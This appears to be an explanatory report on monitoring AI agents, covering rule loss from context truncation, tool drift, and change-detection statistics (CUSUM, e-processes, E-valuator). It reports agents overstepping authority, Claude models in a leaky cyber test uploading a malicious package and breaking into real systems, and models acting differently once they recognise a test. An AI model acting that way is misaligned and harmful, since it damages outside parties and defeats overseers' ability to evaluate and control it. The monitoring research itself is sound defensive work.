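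When a run's history becomes too long, the software around the model summarises or removes older parts, and the agent sometimes breaks a rule because it can no longer see it. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, showed that this process can silently delete standing rules that the agent had obeyed while they were visible. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) compared runs with degraded and intact rules, using five models in ten areas of work and 250 runs per condition. The task, the pressure and the opportunity to do something unsafe stayed the same. Agents overstepped their authority in 62 percent of runs with degraded rules and in none with intact rules. A test too short to trigger summarising cannot reveal this problem. The operator can largely avoid it by keeping the rules out of the part of the history that the software shortens.

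An agent can also keep information for too long. *Position* (Siu, He et al., 2026) points out that many security benchmarks clear the agent's context between tasks, so they miss cases where an agent sees a password during development, stores it in memory and later writes it into production code.

A lasting change in behaviour does not always mean something is wrong. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), language models directed a humanoid robot that was supposed to check its battery, camera and proximity sensors. Once the battery fell below 15 percent, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked only the battery, for up to 15 and 12 turns in a row. This broke the procedure but was not a safety violation, because the robot was supposed to refuse requests when its battery was low anyway. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) explains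 more generally that an agent that changes its priorities after new intelligence arrives may be adapting properly, and that testers have no agreed criterion for distinguishing this from goal drift.

### Tools that change after approval

The tools an agent uses may change even if the agent doesn't. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to 59 real tools over eleven weeks, during which the tools' recorded version numbers stayed the same. The responses of seven tools changed. Three of these were weather tools with ordinary content updates. Another, which recommends Amazon cloud documentation, changed gradually until its responses no longer resembled the originals. For the other three, the form of the error messages changed after a reinstallation, because the tools'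 version numbers did not fix the version of a software library they depended on. None of the changes appeared malicious.

ProbeID detects such changes by retesting the tools. When the operator first approves a tool, ProbeID sends it up to 512 test requests and records the responses. Later it resends some or all of these requests and compares the new responses with the old ones. If they differ too much, ProbeID blocks the tool.

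Chen and colleagues tried this on 16 agent tasks in which they had replaced some tools with versions that returned wrong values. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 tasks without ProbeID and in 9 with it. All the remaining errors came from two tools whose changes did not affect any of the recorded test requests. One worked with stored data, and the test requests asked about data that nobody had stored. The other accepted only seven different test requests. Repeating the same requests more often would not have helped with either tool.

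The benchmark's success score counted every task as completed, with or without the wrong values. A shop that monitored only completed migrations could miss a currency converter that had started returning wrong prices. Checking the tools separately can catch this, but each full check takes up to 512 requests per tool, and the operator has to record new responses after every legitimate update.

### A test environment connected to the internet

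A mistake in an agent's environment can also expose behaviour that no earlier test brought out. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find secret information by breaking into a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but the test environment was mistakenly connected to it. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

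In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also attacked real systems.

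Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment, but it also found that the models acted recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model's actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, because it had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

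Average failure rates can hide a problem like this. Anthropic's first report, in July, covered three of the incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 test runs searched, or about 1 in 23,500. When Anthropic later built an exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Even a very large number of ordinary tests can provide little evidence about a situation that hardly ever occurs in them.

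Anthropic is cautious about the newer models' results because those models caused harm only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated. Models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. If so, more tests only give a more precise estimate of how they behave in tests.

### Lasting shifts and isolated failures

The hazard describes how often trouble begins. How useful a running monitor is also depends on whether the trouble continues.

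Suppose the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of writing one batch to the wrong table and then working normally again. If the mistake produces an error message, the likelihood ratio from the earlier example rises by a factor of 4, and the next eight clean steps bring it back to about 1. Waiting longer does not help, because the agent's later steps give no further evidence of the mistake. A monitor could raise an alarm at every error, but 5 percent of steps return errors in a healthy migration, so there would be about fifty false alarms in 1,000 steps. Repeated full-length rehearsals can measure how often such isolated failures happen, and a commit check can block the harmful ones.

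A change detector is useful when a problem persists, because each batch after the problem begins can add evidence. This applies to the price error, GPT-5 mini's repeated violations, and a tool that keeps returning wrong values. The price error may have been equally likely to begin at any step, but it persisted once it began, so a constant hazard does not rule out a lasting change.

Studies of drift do not always separate the two. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested eight models on 648 tasks, with four attempts per model at each task. It counted a run as drifting if it contained certain forbidden tool calls, whether or not the agent then returned to its authorised work. At least one attempt succeeded without overstepping on 86 percent of tasks, but on average only about a third of the attempts at a task did. To judge whether a change detector would help, an operator would need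 to know how long the unauthorised behaviour lasted.

Some runs go wrong from the start. In the coding experiment, the one Grok Code Fast 1 run that ignored the rule about login tokens did so at all 12 requests. A detector that took its baseline from the first few requests of that run would have detected no change, so the baseline has to come from other runs known to be healthy.

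## How a change detector trades delay against false alarms

A lasting problem, such as the price error, leaves evidence at every step. A change detector adds up this evidence and raises an alarm once the total is large enough. In the standard version of the theory, which Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011) review in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, the observations follow one probability distribution, f₀, before an unknown step τ and another, f₁, from τ onwards.

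### Page's CUSUM

Suppose an automatic check flags any migration step that looks odd, such as one with a retry or an unusual average price. It flags 5 percent of healthy steps and 30 percent of steps once the price error has begun. For now, suppose the steps are independent.

The shop could treat every flag as an alarm. Shewhart's control charts, an early tool of factory quality control, do this by comparing only the latest measurement with fixed limits. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, note that ignoring earlier measurements can delay detection unacceptably when the change is small. In the migration, treating every flag as an alarm would also cause about fifty false alarms per healthy run.

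In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It keeps a running total *W* of the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, but resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ln(f₁(x_t) / f₀(x_t))), starting from W₀ = 0

x_t is the observation at step *t*. A flag adds ln(0.30/0.05) = 1.792 to the total *W*, and a clean step changes it by ln(0.70/0.95) = −0.305. The detector raises an alarm when *W* reaches a threshold *h*. The table shows ten steps of the migration, starting from *W* = 0 after step 394. The price error begins at step 400.

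| Step | Observation | *W* before the reset | *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 395 | clean | −0.31 | 0 |
| 396 | flag | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 397 | clean | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| 398 | clean | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 399 | clean | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 400 | clean | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 401 | clean | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 402 | clean | −0.04 | 0 |
| 403 | flag | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 404 | flag | 3.58 | 3.58 |

The flag at step 396 is a coincidence, and the six clean steps after it bring the total back to zero at step 402. By chance, those six include the first three failing steps. Two flags then raise the total to 3.58, still below the alarm threshold of 6.9. Starting from zero, an alarm requires four flags in a row, or five within eleven steps.

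The reset keeps a long healthy period from hiding a later problem. Each healthy step lowers the total by 0.20 on average, so without resets the total would be about −80 when the price error began. Each failing step raises it by 0.32 on average, so the total would take about 250 failing steps to return to zero. With the reset, *W* equals the strongest evidence for a change across all possible starting steps, so the operator does not have to guess when the problem began.

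### Three ways to score a detector

Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) point out in *Beyond boundaries* that, for a fixed average run length to false alarm, no detector has the shortest average delay for every step at which the change could start. Statisticians therefore have to choose how to combine the delays into one score, and three ways of doing so are standard.

In the early 1960s, Albert Shiryaev modeled the change as starting at a random time, with the same chance of starting at each step if it hasn't already. He looked for the detector with the shortest average delay among those whose probability of a false alarm stays below a chosen limit. He proved that the best detector calculates the probability that the change has already started and raises an alarm when that probability reaches a threshold.

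Calculating the probability that something has gone wrong requires an estimate of the hazard. If the first four steps of a run all raise flags, that probability is 61 percent with a hazard of 1 in 1,000 per step and 94 percent with a hazard of 1 in 100. The operator of a new agent may not know which hazard is closer to the truth, and the evidence on how hazards change during a run is too uncertain to settle the question.

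Gary Lorden's 1971 criterion does not require a hazard. It sets a minimum average run length to false alarm. Under it, a detector's score is its average delay in the worst case, over both the starting step and everything that happened before it. For CUSUM, the worst history leaves the total at zero when the trouble begins, because the total cannot go below zero. CUSUM's score is therefore the average time the total takes to climb from zero to the threshold.

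Moshe Pollak's 1985 criterion is milder. It still uses the worst starting step, but it averages over all the histories in which no alarm has occurred yet. CUSUM gets the same score under both criteria. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that its total starts at zero, so trouble at the first step is already the worst case under both. Other detectors can score differently under the two criteria.

Lorden proved that the ratio of CUSUM's worst-case delay to the shortest possible worst-case delay approaches 1 as false alarms become very rare. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion at every false-alarm rate. Both proofs assume independent steps and known distributions.

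Under Pollak's criterion, the main rival is the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure. CUSUM uses the strongest evidence for any single starting step, whereas Shiryaev-Roberts adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting steps:

R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) × f₁(x_t) / f₀(x_t), starting from R₀ = 0

An alarm threshold of 1,000 guarantees that the Shiryaev-Roberts detector runs for an average of at least 1,000 healthy steps before a false alarm. Pollak showed that for a version with a random starting value, the gap between its delay and the best possible delay shrinks to zero as false alarms become rare. The ordinary version's delay stays within a constant of the best possible. The ordinary version is also exactly optimal when the operator restarts the detector after each false alarm and the change occurs much later. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky, CUSUM detects early changes faster than Shiryaev-Roberts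 but late changes more slowly.

Exact solutions under Pollak's criterion existed only for special cases until Tajer (2026), in *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*, solved the general problem for independent steps and known distributions. Tajer's method sets a limit on delay, finds the detector with the longest average run length within that limit, and then searches for the smallest limit that still gives the required run length. The resulting rules resemble Shiryaev-Roberts, but their weights and thresholds can change from step to step.

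The practical gain appears to be small. In Tajer's calculations for a small shift in the average of normally distributed data, the new rules reduced the delay by at most about 2 percent compared with the best-tuned Shiryaev-Roberts procedure. A yes-or-no flag also has a simple exact solution, but only up to an average run length of one divided by the healthy flag rate. In the migration that is 20 steps, and the best rule at that setting is to raise an alarm at the first flag. This rule has an average delay of only 3.3 steps, but it raises fifty false alarms per migration.

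### The delay formula

The choice between CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts matters much less than how clearly failing steps differ from healthy ones. The usual measure of this difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the observations come from the failing distribution:

D(f₁‖f₀) = Σ f₁(x) ln(f₁(x) / f₀(x)), summed over all possible observations *x*

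For the flag, this is 0.30 × 1.792 − 0.70 × 0.305, or about 0.324. It is zero only if failing and healthy steps look exactly alike.

Each failing step raises CUSUM's total by D on average, so the total takes about *h*/D steps to climb from zero to the threshold *h*. What remains is to find the threshold that gives the required false-alarm rate. By the same reasoning as for Wald's sequential test, evidence counted from a particular healthy step has a probability of at most e^−h of ever reaching *h*. A false alarm can start from any healthy step, so on average it takes at least e^h steps for one to occur. To get an average run length of γ, it is enough to set *h* to ln γ, which gives:

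delay ≈ ln(average run length to false alarm) / D(f₁‖f₀)

Lorden also proved that no detector can do better than this in the worst case, except for terms that become relatively small as γ grows. Knowing the hazard hardly helps if the observations are informative. In Shiryaev's version of the formula, a hazard of 1 in 1,000 adds only 0.001 to the 0.324 from the flag at each step.

| Flag rate on healthy steps | Flag rate on failing steps | D | Delay at one false alarm per 1,000 healthy steps | Delay at one per 10,000 |
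|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 0.324 | 21 steps | 28 steps |
| 5% | 10% | 0.021 | 330 steps | 450 steps |
| 1% | 30% | 0.778 | 9 steps | 12 steps |

Making false alarms rarer adds little delay, because the delay depends only on the logarithm of their rate. With the original flag, making them ten times rarer adds about seven steps. A weak flag adds far more. If it appears on only 10 percent of failing steps, the delay at the first setting rises from 21 steps to about 330, and the shop would have more than 300 batches to redo. The shop can also shorten the delay by making the check less sensitive to harmless oddities. As the last row shows, reducing the healthy flag rate from 5 to 1 percent more than halves the delay.

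The formula is a good guide to these comparisons, but it overestimates the delay of a well-tuned detector. Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2023), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, note that CUSUM's average run length at threshold h is approximately e^h divided by a constant smaller than one, so a threshold of ln γ produces fewer false alarms than the operator specified. In the flag example, an exact calculation with a threshold of 6.9, the logarithm of 1,000, gives an average delay of 21 steps, as the formula predicts, but only about one false alarm per 11,400 healthy steps. Lowering the threshold to 4.6 reduces the average run length to 1,000 steps and the delay to 14. For the weaker flag, a detector tuned to one false alarm per 1,000 steps has a delay of about 100 steps, less than a third of the 330 the formula predicts.

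These are all averages, and single runs vary widely. With the threshold at 6.9, the standard deviation of the delay is roughly 14 steps. The alarm for the price error would come at about step 421 on average, but it could easily come at step 410 or 440. Any of these is early enough, because the shop does not switch to the new tables until step 940.

### Dependent steps and unfamiliar failures

The example depends on independent steps and known flag rates, and agents are unlikely to provide either.

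Suppose the flag still appears on 5 percent of healthy steps, but half of all flagged steps are followed immediately by another, because one dropped connection causes several retries. Runs of four or more flags then occur about once every 320 steps. Each run raises an alarm at a threshold of 6.9, which was supposed to allow one false alarm in 11,400 steps. This is hard to fix by aiming for fewer false alarms, because the threshold grows only with the logarithm of the intended interval between them, and a long burst of retries can still cross a slightly higher threshold.

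Tze Leung Lai showed in 1998 that an extended CUSUM remains close to optimal for many kinds of dependent data. It uses the probability of each observation given all the earlier ones, and the long-run average of the resulting log-likelihood ratio replaces D in the formula. If retries normally come in bursts, a second retry right after the first then adds little evidence of a change. These probabilities are difficult for the shop to estimate because it needs many healthy runs and at least some failing ones.

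Failing runs are scarcer than healthy ones, and a wrong guess about their flag rate can greatly delay the alarm. Suppose the shop tunes CUSUM to a failing flag rate of 30 percent, but the actual failure raises the rate only to 10 percent. The CUSUM total rises on average only if the flag rate is above about 15 percent, so it falls by about 0.1 per step even while the agent is failing. An alarm then occurs only when several flags happen to come close together, which takes about 430 steps on average with the threshold at 6.9.

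When the failing rate is unknown, Lorden's detector calculates the evidence for every plausible rate and every starting step, then compares the highest result with a slightly higher threshold. Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain that, for a large family of standard distributions, the delay is then, to a first approximation, as short as if the operator had known the rate. Lorden and Pollak later developed simpler versions that estimate the failing rate from the observations so far.

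These methods still require someone to specify what kind of change to detect. They can detect an unexpected flag rate, but not a failure that has no effect on the flag. If the agent starts skipping the steps that usually cause retries, the flag rate may even fall, and a detector designed to detect an increase will not raise an alarm. Some other detectors do not require known distributions. Experiments are needed to determine how well CUSUM works on agent telemetry.

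### Short runs and temporary changes

The average run length to false alarm is most useful for a machine that runs indefinitely. An agent's run ends, so the operator needs to know how likely a false alarm is before then. Sokolov and colleagues show that a long average guarantees nothing about any particular period. A detector with a long average could stay silent for 10,000 steps, whatever happened, and then raise alarms almost constantly.

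CUSUM does much better than that. Its false alarms come at a nearly constant rate after the first few dozen steps, so the probability of at least one in *m* healthy steps is about 1 − (1 − 1/γ)^m. With an average run length γ of 1,000, about 63 percent of healthy 1,000-step migrations would have at least one false alarm. To limit false alarms to 1 percent of healthy migrations, the shop needs an average run length of about 100,000 steps. By the delay formula, this raises the delay to 36 steps, still short compared with the conversion phase.

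The delay can be too long if the trouble begins late. Suppose the agent corrupts its script at step 930, ten steps before it switches the shop to the new tables. If CUSUM's total is zero at that point, the probability of an alarm before the switch is only 16 percent with the threshold at 6.9. Lowering the threshold to 4.6 raises this to 44 percent, but false alarms then come every 1,000 healthy steps instead of every 11,400. The average delay, 21 steps at the higher threshold and 14 at the lower, is a poor guide to whether an alarm will come within the ten steps the shop has. The shop would do better to have someone check the new tables before the switch.

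A change can also end on its own. The agent might use the wrong currency file for eight batches and then return to the right one. Once it does, CUSUM's total tends to fall, and an alarm becomes unlikely even though the eight bad batches are still in the database.

Sokolov and colleagues distinguish changes like water contamination, where an alarm is useful even after the change has ended, from changes like an attack, where a late alarm is worthless. For attacks, they propose replacing the average delay with the probability of detecting the change before it ends. They also replace the average run length with the highest probability of a false alarm in any period of a given length, given that none occurred before that period.

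They tested CUSUM on normally distributed data whose average temporarily rose by one standard deviation. This shift has a divergence of 0.5 per step, so it is easier to detect than the price error in the flag example.

| Probability of a false alarm in the chosen period | Changes of 5 to 10 steps detected in time | Changes of 7 to 15 steps detected in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 86% |
| 1% | 37% | 57% |
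| 0.1% | 13% | 32% |

The chosen period was 10 steps for the shorter changes and 15 for the longer ones. A 1 percent probability in 10 steps corresponds to about one false alarm per 1,000 steps. At that rate the formula gives a delay of about 14 steps, longer than any of the changes in the middle column, so CUSUM could be expected to miss most of them, as it did. Another tenfold reduction in false alarms would add only about five steps of delay in detecting a lasting change, but it cuts the share of these short changes detected from 37 to 13 percent.

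An operator who has some idea of how long the changes last can do slightly better, for example by running CUSUM on only the most recent steps, with a window as long as the longest expected change. At the strictest setting, this raised detection of the shorter changes from 13 to 17 percent. No method in the comparison made short changes easy to detect with very few false alarms.

### How quickly a detector notices a hallucination

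*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the theory to a much faster process, in which a language model writing a text at some point begins to make things up. Each observation is a token, a word or piece of a word that the model produces in one step. The study used RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts in which human annotators had marked the hallucinated passages. Of the 2,700 test texts, 943 contained at least one hallucinated passage.

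In the training texts, about 0.4 percent of faithful tokens were followed by the start of a hallucination, which lasted 11 tokens on average. The detectors used 33 measurements per token, including the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Itkin estimated the divergence between hallucinated and faithful tokens at 3.5 per token, more than ten times the flag's divergence. At one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens, the formula gives a delay of ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

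The measured delays were much longer. All the detectors in the table had the same false-alarm rate of one per 100 tokens.

| Detector | Average delay when it detected the hallucination | Share of hallucinations detected |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Decision trees, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Neural network with memory of earlier tokens | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
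| The same network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The fastest detector also found the fewest hallucinations. An average delay that excludes misses can be short simply because the detector missed the difficult cases. Itkin therefore also calculated a delay that counts each miss as all the tokens from the start of the hallucination to the end of the text. This delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Even the 11.5-token delay is about as long as an average hallucinated passage, and an alarm raised after the passage had ended still counted as a detection.

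One false alarm per 100 tokens is a loose limit. The texts averaged about 120 tokens, so if false alarms came at a steady rate, about 70 percent of entirely faithful texts would have at least one. False alarms may also explain some of the misses, since Itkin counted an alarm before the hallucination began as a miss. To limit false alarms to 1 percent of faithful texts, a detector could raise only about one per 12,000 tokens. By the formula, the delay would rise only from 1.3 to 2.7 tokens, but these detectors already missed most hallucinations at the looser limit.

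The bound of 1.3 tokens is only a rough guide. It treats the measurements for successive tokens as independent, although several of them cover overlapping stretches of text, and Itkin considers it optimistic for that reason. A different method of estimating the divergence gives 1.6 tokens. The bound can also be too high, because the formula is exact only when false alarms are very rare, and the flag example shows that a real detector can beat it at ordinary false-alarm rates. These uncertainties are far too small to explain a ninefold gap.

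Itkin attributes most of the gap, a factor of about 4.5, to the information lost when the detector compresses 33 measurements into one score. That score captured only 0.78 of the estimated 3.5 units of information per token. Using 0.78 in the formula gives a predicted delay of 5.9 tokens. Itkin links the remaining factor of two to the score changing slowly from one token to the next, which makes the formula unreliable over such short distances.

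A better score helped more than a better way of adding up the evidence. The network with CUSUM detected the change 19.3 tokens sooner than the linear classifier. Replacing the linear score with the decision trees accounted for 12.9 of these tokens and adding CUSUM for 4.5, while the network's memory contributed too little to distinguish from chance. But new information does not always improve the score. Itkin added a measurement of how much several fresh answers from the model contradicted each sentence. This raised the estimated divergence by 0.83 but did not shorten the delay, because the retrained score did not use the extra information.

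## Keeping false alarms under control when every step is inspected

### Why repeated tests go wrong

Suppose the shop uses an ordinary statistical test at the 5 percent level to compare the average price in the migrated records with the average it expects from a healthy migration. A healthy migration then has a 5 percent chance of failing any particular test, which is also the false-alarm rate if the shop tests only once, at the end. If the shop tests after every step and halts the agent at the first failure, a healthy migration has to pass every test. For normally distributed data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 percent after 10 tests, 37 percent after 100 and 53 percent after 1,000.

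The chance of a false alarm grows slowly because successive tests share most of their data, but it never stops growing. The test raises an alarm when the deviation exceeds about two standard errors. The largest deviation so far, measured in standard errors, keeps increasing as random fluctuations accumulate, and it eventually passes any fixed limit. A healthy agent that runs long enough is therefore certain to trigger an alarm.

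The shop could divide the 5 percent equally among all the tests, but it would have to know in advance how many tests it would run. Each test would also be stricter than necessary, because the tests overlap so much.

### Betting against a healthy agent

An e-process is a measure of evidence that the shop can inspect as often as it likes. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea as a betting game. A player starts with €1 and, before each step, bets on what the monitor will observe. If the agent is healthy, the odds are fair and the player cannot expect to make money. A large fortune is therefore evidence that something has changed.

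In the earlier example, an automatic check flags 5 percent of healthy steps and 30 percent of failing ones. A player who expects flags at the failing rate can place a bet that multiplies the €1 by 0.30/0.05 = 6 after a flag and by 0.70/0.95 ≈ 0.737 after a step with no flag. On healthy steps, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 0.737 = 1, so the bet is fair. The player's wealth is the same likelihood ratio that Wald's test uses.

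In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville published the result that makes this useful. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) calls it Ville's inequality:

probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α ≤ α, if the agent is healthy

For α = 5 percent, the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches €20. If many players bet on healthy runs and each stops on reaching €20, their average wealth cannot exceed €1, because every bet is fair. At most one player in twenty can therefore reach €20, since a larger share would by itself bring the average above €1.

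Here is a short example in which the player starts betting at step 400, just as the price error begins.

| Step | Observation | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | flag | €6.00 |
| 401 | clean | €4.42 |
| 402 | clean | €3.26 |
| 403 | flag | €19.55 |
| 404 | clean | €14.40 |
| 405 | flag | €86.40 |

The wealth is just below the threshold at step 403 and above it at step 405. The 5 percent false-alarm limit holds even if the shop checks after every step and stops the run early or lets it continue for any reason.

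Each bet has to be fair given everything that came before it, but the steps do not have to be independent. Suppose again that half of all flagged steps in a healthy run are followed immediately by another flagged step. Right after a flag, the average multiplier is then 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0.737, or about 3.4, so the player's money grows even on healthy runs. To make the game fair, the shop has to change the odds after each flag, which requires knowing how often one flag follows another in healthy runs. Ville's inequality accounts for repeated looks, but it still relies on an accurate description of healthy behaviour.

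### Unknown failures and unknown starting points

A player who expects a flag rate of 30 percent loses money if the failing rate is really 10 percent. The shop can guard against this by dividing the €1 equally among four players, who expect 10, 20, 30 and 50 percent. Their combined bets are still fair, so the alarm threshold stays at €20.

This arrangement, known as a mixture, delays the alarm somewhat. If one player has the right rate, that player's €0.25 has to grow by a factor of 80 instead of 20 to trigger the alarm alone. At a failure rate of 30 percent, that growth takes about 14 steps instead of 9. At 10 percent, it takes about 210 steps instead of 145, but a player who bet everything on 30 percent would probably never reach €20.

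A second problem is that nobody knows when the trouble will start. If it starts at step 400, a player who has been betting since step 1 has almost no money left by then, much like a CUSUM that never resets.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves this by starting a new game at every step, each with a new player who brings €1. Adding up the wealth of all the players gives a version of the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, and taking the wealth of the richest player gives a version of CUSUM. The classical versions require a full description of healthy and failing behaviour, but these work without one as long as the bets are fair when the agent is healthy.

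A monitor can also use a mixture of e-detectors. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that such a mixture is itself an e-detector, and that the number of components it needs depends on the alarm threshold and on how much failing behaviour differs from healthy behaviour.

### A limit for the whole run or an average between alarms

A single e-process gives a stricter guarantee than an e-detector. By Ville's inequality, it limits the probability that a monitor ever raises a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines this guarantee.

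An e-detector instead guarantees a minimum average run length to false alarm. After *t* healthy steps, the players have brought a total of €*t*, and their combined wealth averages no more than that. If the alarm threshold is €1,000, the average time to a false alarm is therefore at least 1,000 steps. But, as with CUSUM, most healthy 1,000-step migrations could still have a false alarm. A €20 threshold would guarantee an average of only 20 steps.

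When the operator knows the maximum length of a run, the monitor can meet the stricter guarantee and still detect changes that begin late. For a migration of 1,000 steps, the shop divides a single €1 among 1,000 players, one for each possible starting step. Since the total stake is €1, Ville's inequality applies, and a threshold of €20 limits false alarms to 5 percent of healthy migrations. To reach that threshold, the player who enters when the price error begins has to multiply a stake of €0.001 by 20,000. By the classical delay formula, this takes about 31 steps, compared with 21 for an average run length of 1,000.

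Allowing for runs ten times as long would add only another seven steps. But a service that runs indefinitely would have to divide the €1 among infinitely many players. Later players would get almost nothing, so the later a change came, the longer it would take to detect. For such a service, a limit on the average run length is more practical.

### E-valuator: from scores to alarms

So far, the shop has needed to know how often its check flags healthy steps. Many operators have only a verifier, a model that scores how well a run is going, and do not know how its scores behave. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, developed a method that turns such scores into alarms with a limited false-alarm rate:

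1. The operator collects finished runs and labels each one according to whether its final answer was correct. The verifier scores each run after every action.
2. E-valuator divides the runs randomly into two halves. From the first half, it trains a separate classifier for each step, which estimates the probability of success from all the scores so far.
3. It turns this estimate into a likelihood ratio by dividing the odds of failure given the scores by the odds of failure among all runs. If 80 percent of runs succeed, the overall odds of failure are 1 to 4. If the scores so far suggest a 50 percent chance of success, the odds are 1 to 1 and the ratio is 4.
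4. It calculates these ratios for the successful runs in the second half and records the highest value that each run reaches. It then chooses one of the largest of these values as the alarm threshold.
5. During a new run, it raises an alarm the first time the ratio exceeds the threshold.

If the ratios were exact, the threshold could be 1/α, by Ville's inequality. They are only estimates, so E-valuator needs the fourth step. Using the highest value from each run accounts for the repeated checks, however strongly the scores at different steps depend on each other.

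The guarantee depends on α, the highest acceptable share of successful runs with a false alarm, and δ, the chance that an unlucky set of calibration runs makes the threshold too low. If the threshold is the highest value from *n* successful runs, the chance that it is too low is at most (1 − α)ⁿ, so *n* has to be at least 59 when α and δ are both 5 percent. The same calculation applies to a one-time check with no failures. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) traces such thresholds and minimum sample sizes to earlier work on classification.

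With fewer than 59 successful runs in the second half of the data, E-valuator sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alarm. The operator therefore needs about 118 successful runs in total, plus failed runs to train the classifiers. These settings cap the overall false-alarm rate at α + δ, which is 10 percent. Lowering that cap to 5 percent, divided between α and δ as in the paper's experiments, requires 116 successful runs in the second half.

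### Results and token savings

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six sets of mathematics and question-answering tasks. They used two agents with tools and one model, Claude Sonnet 4, that reasoned step by step. In the main experiments, they calibrated E-valuator on 20 percent of the runs and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 50 random splits of the data.

The table shows results at an allowed false-alarm rate of 40 percent on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The last column is calculated from the other two.

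| Method | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Alarms that are correct if half of all runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% | 72% |
| Raw verifier, alarm when the score falls below 40% | 84% | 60% | 58% |
| Estimated ratios with a threshold from Ville's inequality | 84% | 41% | 67% |
| Raw scores with E-valuator's threshold method | 36% | 12% | 75% |

The raw verifier caught slightly more failures but also stopped most of the successful runs. Better calibrated scores would not necessarily fix this. Suppose a verifier correctly gives 99 percent of runs a 0.5 percent chance of success and the other 1 percent a 50 percent chance. Stopping only the runs with less than a 1 percent chance would still stop about half of the runs that would have succeeded.

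The last row shows what the likelihood ratios add. With the same threshold method, the raw scores caught fewer than half as many failures as E-valuator. But they also caused fewer false alarms, so part of the difference comes from their stricter threshold. The 40 percent limit on false alarms is also very loose. An operator who had to investigate every alarm would want a much lower limit, and E-valuator would then catch fewer failures.

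Stopping failed runs early saves tokens, but false alarms also stop runs that would have succeeded. On the MATH set, E-valuator used 84 percent of the original tokens, and accuracy fell from 57 to 49 percent, which is 86 percent of the original. The other methods needed more than 98 percent of the tokens for similar accuracy. E-valuator's result is only slightly better than skipping a random 16 percent of the problems, which would save about as many tokens and keep 84 percent of the correct answers. The best reported result improved more on random skipping, keeping up to 90 percent of the accuracy with 80 percent of the tokens.

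E-valuator predicts whether the final answer will be wrong. It does not locate the step where the trouble began, because each run is labeled only by its outcome. On MATH, many alarms came after the first action, which may reflect a hard problem rather than a mistake the agent had already made. The average time to an alarm, such as 5.5 steps on MATH with a 30 percent limit, is therefore measured from the start of the run and is not a detection delay. The runs were also short. For the migration, training one classifier per step would mean up to 1,000 classifiers, and the shop would not know from an alarm at step 430 which batches to redo.

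### Whether accumulating evidence is worth the trouble

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared E-valuator with a simpler monitor that raises an alarm as soon as a single score falls below a calibrated threshold. On mathematics problems, the simpler monitor caught a similar share of the wrong solutions, but earlier, about halfway through. With a threshold of 1/α, E-valuator exceeded its false-alarm limit for one of the two models when the limit was 5 or 10 percent, but with a calibrated threshold it stayed within its limit.

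This seems to contradict the HotpotQA results, where thresholds on raw scores did badly, but the quality of the verifier may explain the difference. Schirmer and colleagues used a model trained to rate steps in mathematical solutions. At a false-alarm limit of about 30 percent, monitors using its scores caught over 90 percent of the wrong solutions. When they replaced these scores with the probabilities that the solving model assigned to its own words, the monitors caught only about half. If a single score is very informative, accumulating many of them adds little.

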